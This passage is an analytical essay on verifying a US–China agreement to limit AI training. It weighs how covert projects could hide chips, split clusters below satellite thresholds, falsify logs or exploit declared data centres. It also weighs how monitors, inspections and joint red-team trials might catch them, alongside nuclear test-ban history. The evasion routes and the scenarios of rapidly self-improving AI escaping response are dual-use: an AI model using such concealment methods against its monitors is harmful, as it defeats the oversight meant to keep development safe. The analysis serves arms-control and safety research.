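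The two numbers may also have different denominators. Alexander writes at one point that the United States could be confident of locating 98.5 percent of *China's* chips. If China owned a sixth of the world total, the remaining 1.5 percent would be 500,000 H100-equivalents, exactly the size of the project in the scenario. If it owned a tenth, as it does now, the remainder would be 300,000.

The range in the project's supplement on covert projects depends on conditions that favour the monitors. It assumes that the United States carries out the plan competently and that China starts diverting chips only one year before the agreement. A government that expected such an agreement could start earlier. China already has enough smuggled chips for a project that needs 500,000, although they would be slow by 2029.

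### Why the authors expect it to take a decade

Alexander reports that a hidden project of this kind would need "somewhere north of a decade" to reach an AI that could rapidly improve itself and give its owner a decisive advantage. The authors argue that progress depends mainly on computing power. They assume that about half of the 200 million H100-equivalents go to AI research and development, and that the covert project would have 200 times less than that. One of them writes in a comment on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that the project would have about 30 times less than the leading laboratories had before the deal.

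Some readers doubted that a hidden project would need more than ten years to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses the best humans. In the scenario, the countries stop about a year before they would have built it, and the agreement makes nearly all AI research public.

A simple calculation shows what the answer depends on. If the covert project has 500,000 H100-equivalents and that is a thirtieth of what a leading laboratory had, the laboratory had about 15 million. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of g each year, the project can match the laboratory's old level with training runs of the same length after

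t = log(R) / log(g) years,

where R is how many times more computing power the laboratory had.

| Size of covert project | R | Requirement falls threefold a year | Falls by a factor of 1.5 a year | Falls by a factor of 1.3 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 30 | 3.1 years | 8.4 years | 13.0 years |
| 1.5 million | 10 | 2.1 years | 5.7 years | 8.8 years |
| 3 million | 5 | 1.5 years | 4.0 years | 6.1 years |

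This is far simpler than the paper's model. A covert project could train for longer than a commercial laboratory would, which would shorten these times. But after matching the old level, the project would still have to go beyond it.

The rate at which training becomes more efficient matters more than the number of hidden chips. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability was falling about threefold a year. At that rate, the smallest project in the table would catch up with the old frontier in about three years. Keeping it behind for ten years would require the annual factor to stay below about 1.4.

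The plan is meant to slow this improvement. Regulators would steer companies towards larger training runs and away from new methods, because a government can switch off a data centre but cannot take back a published idea. The plan assumes that a covert project would learn the published methods, and depends on that project being unable to get the chips.

They also assume that the project could not secretly use the powerful AI systems in licensed data centres for its research, because monitors would watch what those systems were doing. They further assume that detection would keep improving. One author wrote that by 2040 they would be very confident that no covert project existed, thanks to better lie detectors and private checks on computing.

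On these assumptions, the authors estimate about a 10 percent chance that a covert project would match top human experts in every field before 2040 without being caught. They think the agreement itself is more likely to fail, with about a 50 percent chance that it would collapse or seriously weaken by then.

### What the critics say

Several critics think someone will find a far more efficient way to train AI. In the online discussion of *AI 2040*, one argued that researchers would probably publish a method that could produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and that counting chips would then be useless. He wanted governments to restrict AI knowledge to people with security clearances instead of making it public. Another participant replied that the American and Chinese governments would then both know the method and could each use it secretly.

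A defender of the plan estimated that about 90 percent of progress in methods depends on a lot of computing power to test them. One of the scenario's authors added that people have long worked on brain-inspired AI designs without such a breakthrough, which suggests that one is hard to achieve. This is reasonable evidence against a sudden leap in any given year, but weaker evidence against one over a decade in which, according to the scenario, millions of expert-level AI systems are at work.

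How quickly monitors detect a violation also matters. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that the plan allows enormous data centres as long as nobody uses them for forbidden research. A government breaking the agreement could start using them for that research at once. If monitors took several days to notice, the essay warns, AI might already have improved itself beyond anyone's ability to respond. For this kind of breakout, quickly detecting a change in the declared data centres matters more than finding a small hidden project.

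Under the plan, each country would put nearly all its data centres where the other could destroy them, and fit its chips so that they stopped working without regular permission from the other side. *AI 2040: Is It Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, doubts that leaders would know when to act on this threat. Radar can detect incoming missiles, but the sign of dangerous AI research might be a disputed judgement by a panel of experts. A comment in an *AI 2040 Plan A thread* says that the people in charge can explain away evidence of a violation.

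The same essay objects to the monitoring itself, because if nearly everyone uses AI for work and private advice, a government that can read every data centre's traffic can watch almost everything people do. One of the scenario's authors replied that this danger would be even greater under most alternatives, and that the plan would still work if a much larger share of ordinary use were private. Cankaya's hashes and sealed rooms could reduce the problem, because monitors would not see the traffic, but they are among the parts of the system that nobody has yet shown to work.

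## Whether the test-ban comparison holds for AI

A government that broke a limit on AI training could hide the training among permitted computing, much as it could have hidden an underground nuclear test among earthquakes. The table compares the two problems, using the test ban as it stood in 1963.

| | Underground nuclear test | Secret training run |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Seismic waves | Chips, electricity use, cooling, network traffic |
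| Innocent background | Earthquakes | Permitted AI work and ordinary data centres |
| Means of concealment | Small bombs, soft ground, large cavities | Smuggled chips, many small sites, false logs |
| Time to detect it before it is finished | None | Days to months |
| Value of one small violation | Usually modest | Unknown, possibly very large |
| What inspectors might learn | Locations and weaknesses of military forces | Trade secrets, military uses, how fast the state can expand its computing |

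### What the two disputes share

Monitors can find large violations in both cases, so the argument is mostly about small ones. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, ask at what size each part of an AI agreement would stop working. They expect that monitors could track new chips and watch declared ones even under a low limit on training. The search for hidden sites would fail first. Satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough power for roughly 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones.

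Whether satellite monitoring is good enough depends on the training limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft US–China agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations. Running at 40 percent of their top speed, 10,000 H100 chips would reach that limit in about three days. They would need almost ten months to reach 10²⁶. The draft also forbids anyone to keep chips with more computing power than 16 H100s together outside monitored facilities, and 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10²⁴. But monitors could not enforce that rule by satellite, so they would depend on sales records, informants and intelligence to find groups of between 16 and 10,000 chips.

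Both disputes also rely on an indirect measure of what governments care about. Seismologists could permanently correct the conversion from magnitude to yield because the rock under a test site stays the same, but a conversion from training compute to ability would soon be out of date because training methods keep improving. Scher and colleagues concede that their own limit on training compute has this problem.

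In his August 2026 article *Proving the Negative*, Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, starts from the point that better instruments cannot settle how much doubt to accept. Drawing on Gallagher's work on the politics of verification, he writes that the three inspections Khrushchev offered and the seven Washington wanted were both political judgements about tolerable uncertainty.

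The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that civilian nuclear material does not go into weapons, has an agreed standard for detection. It treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb and aims for at least a 90 percent chance of detecting the diversion of the most sensitive material (Mauricio Baker, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, 2023). For AI, governments have not agreed on how much hidden computing would be dangerous or what chance of missing it would be acceptable.

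### Where the cases differ

A nuclear explosion is over in less than a second, so monitors can only discover it afterwards. An AI training run lasts longer, which gives them a chance to detect it while it is under way. If they had a 2 percent chance of noticing a run each day, they would catch a 100-day run 87 percent of the time but a three-day run only 6 percent of the time. They would therefore lose most of this advantage if the limit on training were low enough to prohibit runs that short.

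Monitors would also need to detect a training run quickly, because a trained model is a file that its owner can copy. An inspector who arrives a month after an underground test can still look for radioactive rock, and the tester has gained only the results of one experiment. But a state caught after a training run can hide copies of the model and keep using them. Daley writes that detection at that stage provides information but comes too late to serve as a warning.

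AI monitors would have a big advantage over the test-ban negotiators because AI chip production depends on a few companies. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only one, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits. If tracking failed, governments could stop production altogether. The test-ban negotiators had no such control over supply, because their treaty did not limit bomb material. Chips already sold are harder to control. Epoch AI has traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to particular companies, but knowing who owns a chip does not always show where it is.

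Seismologists could share their earthquake records because these revealed no commercial or military secrets. The innocent activity that could be mistaken for secret AI training consists of products, research and military work that the owners want to protect. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) studied how such mixed uses affect arms control. Daley borrows their example of a missile silo, which is easy to recognise, and a fermenter, which may be making beer, vaccines or biological weapons. He places AI data centres in between, because a large one is easy to see but its purpose is hard to determine.

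#### The value of cheating

A lasting lead in AI might be worth more than any penalty. Under the condition given earlier for the Bethe Panel's argument, a state with a 90 percent chance of being caught gains from cheating only if success is worth more than nine times the harm it would suffer if caught. A few small nuclear tests are unlikely to be worth that much, but an AI system that gave a state a permanent advantage might be, and other countries might then be unable to penalize that state. So for AI, only the chance of catching a state before it gains that advantage should count.

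Penalties are uncertain even without such an advantage. NIPP (2026), in a paper critical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the agreement. Iklé raised a similar worry in 1961.

Daley himself calls the nuclear analogy "methodological, not strategic". Some nuclear agreements depended on both sides accepting that they were roughly equal and could destroy each other. The leader in an AI race has little reason to accept monitoring if it expects its lead to last. Daley's proposals are based on the assumption that both countries want protection from surprise, but he does not claim that they do.

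#### Critics of the nuclear comparison

Other critics object to the technical comparison. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nuclear verification depends on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, and that there is no comparable way to detect a harmful outcome from AI before it happens. This is a strong objection to a treaty about what models may do, but a weaker one to a treaty that relies on counting chips, which are physical objects. The nuclear standards also looked less objective in 1959, when two delegations interpreted the same records differently.

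*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) concludes that AI research looks harder to detect than the activities covered by earlier treaties. Only data centres and chips leave much physical trace, and research needs relatively few chips. An agreement that limited only very large training runs could work even if research went undetected, but the MIRI draft could not, because it also restricts research to stop better methods from undermining its limit on compute.

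### Why inspection can endanger the inspected state

The Soviet Union feared that inspectors looking for nuclear tests would also find targets for an attack. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this kind of fear is the main obstacle to arms control generally. A state has to show enough to prove that it is complying, but what it shows may also help a rival attack it or win an arms race.

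In their model, one state might arm secretly and another monitors it. An agreement with inspections is possible only if some level of access satisfies

r ≤ p ≤ s,

where p is the chance that monitors detect cheating. The lower limit, r, is the lowest chance that would deter the monitored state from cheating. The upper limit, s, is the highest chance it can allow before the monitors learn so much that their government would do better to attack or start an arms race than to keep the agreement. If r is greater than s, no amount of inspection will work. If the rival can already reach r from outside, for example with satellites, the two states can do without inspectors.

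Iraq is their clearest example. By 1996 it had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, but it kept obstructing inspectors. To be sure that nothing remained, the inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that had hidden the programmes. That office also organised his personal security, and the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. The CIA had also penetrated the inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, just as opponents of a test ban had interpreted the Soviet refusal of inspectors.

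Democracies have also feared what inspections would reveal. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of its forces partly because they would have shown how far its stocks of war material had run down. The naval powers did agree to limit large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies and newspapers to count.

An inspector in an AI data centre could learn which sites do military work, where a country is short of equipment and how quickly it could expand its computing. A government with no secret training run might refuse access for these reasons, so a refusal would be weak evidence of cheating, as the Soviet refusal was.

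In the model, even the temptation of a lasting lead would not prevent a deal if inspections revealed whether a state was cheating and nothing else. Monitors with enough access would discover a violation at once, and the other side would be no worse off than in an open race. This assumes that the other side could respond as quickly as it could have without the deal. A country that had paused its AI development for several years might not be able to, so the result is less reassuring for a long pause than for a limit that lets both sides keep working.

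### Daley's feedback loop

Daley argues that these problems make one another worse. A government that fears spying restricts what monitors can see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use this doubt to demand stronger proof. Stronger proof requires more access, which increases the fear of spying.

Daley thinks AI will speed this up, because analysts will be able to infer more from the same data. They could work out the timing of a laboratory's experiments from a series of reports on chip use, and the reliability of a country's computers from a record of breakdowns. The monitors could also store the data and analyse it again years later with better systems. He concludes that better monitoring technology can leave less room for an agreement.

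The test-ban talks support part of this argument. When the United States accepted fewer stations on Soviet soil, it asked to search a larger area on each inspection to make up for the lost access. But the number of inspections it wanted fell as seismology improved. Doubt at home did not raise that number, though it made it harder for Kennedy to lower it further.

The later history that Coe and Vaynman describe is mostly evidence against Daley's claim about stronger monitors. Talks on freezing the number of missiles failed in 1964, but a similar agreement, SALT I, succeeded in 1972 because satellites could by then count missile silos. Better monitoring from outside made inspectors unnecessary. It can also make inspectors less threatening, because a state has less reason to keep them out once its rival knows its secrets.

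Daley's claim is more plausible for data that a government hands over under an agreement. A better analyst detects more cheating from the same records but also learns more secrets from them. The first effect makes r easier to reach and the second may lower s, so the room for agreement shrinks only if the second effect is larger. Daley gives no historical example of this, so it remains only a reasonable warning about AI.

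Governments can also escape the loop for political reasons. In a 2026 book, Jane Vaynman argues that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or unrest at home can make rivals more willing to agree, sometimes to light monitoring and sometimes to very intrusive checks. The Soviet Union admitted American seismologists soon after Gorbachev came to power, although the instruments and the fear of spying had existed for years.

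#### How well his remedies might work

Daley's main remedy, which he calls filterability, is that monitoring equipment should reveal whether a state is following the rule and as little else as possible, and that the state should be able to check what the equipment recorded. This has worked for missiles. In the first round of talks on intermediate-range missiles, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised it could not accept them itself. The 1987 treaty instead used a sensor at a missile factory that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. Under a later treaty, inspectors counted warheads under soft covers that hid their shape.

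Those checks were fairly simple, because inspectors only had to count objects or tell one type of missile from another. Confirming that a warhead is genuine is closer to the problem in AI, because the measurements contain a lot of secret information. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) explains that proving such data leaks nothing sensitive is difficult. Its design avoids recording a full spectrum and gives inspectors only the few counts they need. An AI monitor might similarly receive only a yes or no, but a long series of answers could still reveal a pattern. Daley admits that nobody knows whether filterability would hold up against a state.

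His second proposal is that experts test suggested ways of cheating under conditions agreed in advance, disclose who paid for the work and state their margins of error. This might have helped with the large-cavity dispute, which continued for decades with evidence from very few nuclear experiments.

A testing panel would work less well if each side rejected the other's evidence, as the Soviet delegates did after the side-by-side seismograph test of 1959. Daley accepts that such a panel is of little use unless both sides trust it.

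### What an AI version of Project Vela would measure

Project Vela and the American tests of the early 1960s let seismologists check their estimates against explosions of known size. A similar check for AI would need hidden training runs whose details the organisers knew. One team would try to conceal forbidden work in a real data centre while a team of monitors looked for it. The organisers would then report how many runs the monitors found, how long detection took, how often the monitors accused an honest operator and what secrets they learned.

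Such trials would be much easier to arrange than nuclear tests. If monitors found all of 30 independent hidden runs, they could be 95 percent confident that they would catch more than 90 percent of runs like them. It would take more work to show, with the same confidence, that fewer than one honest job in 10,000 causes an alarm. Monitors would have to check about 30,000 honest jobs without a false alarm. The results would apply only to the methods of cheating that someone had tried. American teams might not think of the tricks a Chinese team would use, so each country would want to attack equipment that the other trusted.

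A few small pieces of this work exist. The closest AI equivalent to a seismic detection threshold comes from Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* They calculated that a power meter alone could, in the worst case, miss hidden computing equal to 1.16 times a machine's declared capacity. Under the strictest conditions, with monitors re-running the declared work, that fell to about 6 percent.

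Harack's *AI Verification* (2026) describes a joint demonstration by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined. All three could inspect the code before they ran it on private data from more than one organisation, and the owners did not reveal their data to one another. The participants were cooperating, so the trial tested privacy, not the ability to detect cheating. Harack thinks today's tools are probably good enough for commercial models, but would not rely on them to protect state secrets against the United States or China.

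Experts still disagree about the prospects for hardware checks between rival states. The UN brief reports that some think the checks would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while others think they are impossible. Estimates of unidentified earthquakes also varied widely before Vela, and more measurement brought the estimates closer together.

Daley's model for joint testing is the Group of Scientific Experts, an international body that spent two decades developing methods for monitoring nuclear tests. Governments later built those methods into the 1996 test-ban treaty. AI is changing too fast for a programme of that length, so he suggests short rounds of tests that could begin within individual countries or unofficially. The American environmental group that set up seismometers in Kazakhstan in 1986 is a precedent for unofficial rounds.

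### What an AI version of the partial ban would limit

The partial ban of 1963 covered the tests that each side could already monitor and left the rest for later. Baker recommends a similarly limited verification system for AI, which governments can extend when they have the political will. He also wants ways to check chips without exposing secrets, at an acceptable cost. With both, he expects the main problems of verifying limits on large training runs to be no worse than those states have managed in nuclear arms control.

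His evidence is encouraging but incomplete. He examined three kinds of nuclear agreement and found no known major failure in the strongest monitoring system for each. The international test-ban network, for example, detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests. But few states are known to have attempted serious violations under these systems, and his evidence would not include any violation that stayed secret.

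Early systems also had serious gaps. The IAEA originally concentrated on facilities that governments declared, and Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in buildings next to some of them. After the programme was discovered in 1991, the agency gained wider powers to look for undeclared sites. Baker notes that improvements spread faster when the agency already had the authority to make them than when each country had to ratify a new agreement. He therefore wants the first AI agreement to allow for later changes. But a limited system might give governments false confidence, as the IAEA's early inspections did.

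The AI counterpart could begin with the largest data centres. Governments would declare every site above about 10 megawatts, and their rivals could use satellites to check that the list was complete. The governments would then limit only training runs too large for smaller sites to finish in a reasonable time. Daley considers an easier first step, in which the United States and China would declare very large runs in advance and let each other monitor them. The runs could be as large as each country liked, so both would get some warning without having to stop. Scher and colleagues also propose to reach their much stricter limits in stages.

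A partial limit on AI would be vulnerable to the research it permitted. Researchers could find ways to reach the forbidden abilities with less computing, and the limit would eventually have to cover clusters too small for satellites to find. The partial test ban did not have this problem, because the underground tests that continued after 1963 did not make it any easier to hide an explosion in the atmosphere.

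The parties to an AI agreement would also have much less time to improve their monitoring. The comprehensive test-ban treaty came 33 years after the partial ban. If the computing needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations to train today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years. A cluster of 10,000 H100 chips could do that training in three days.
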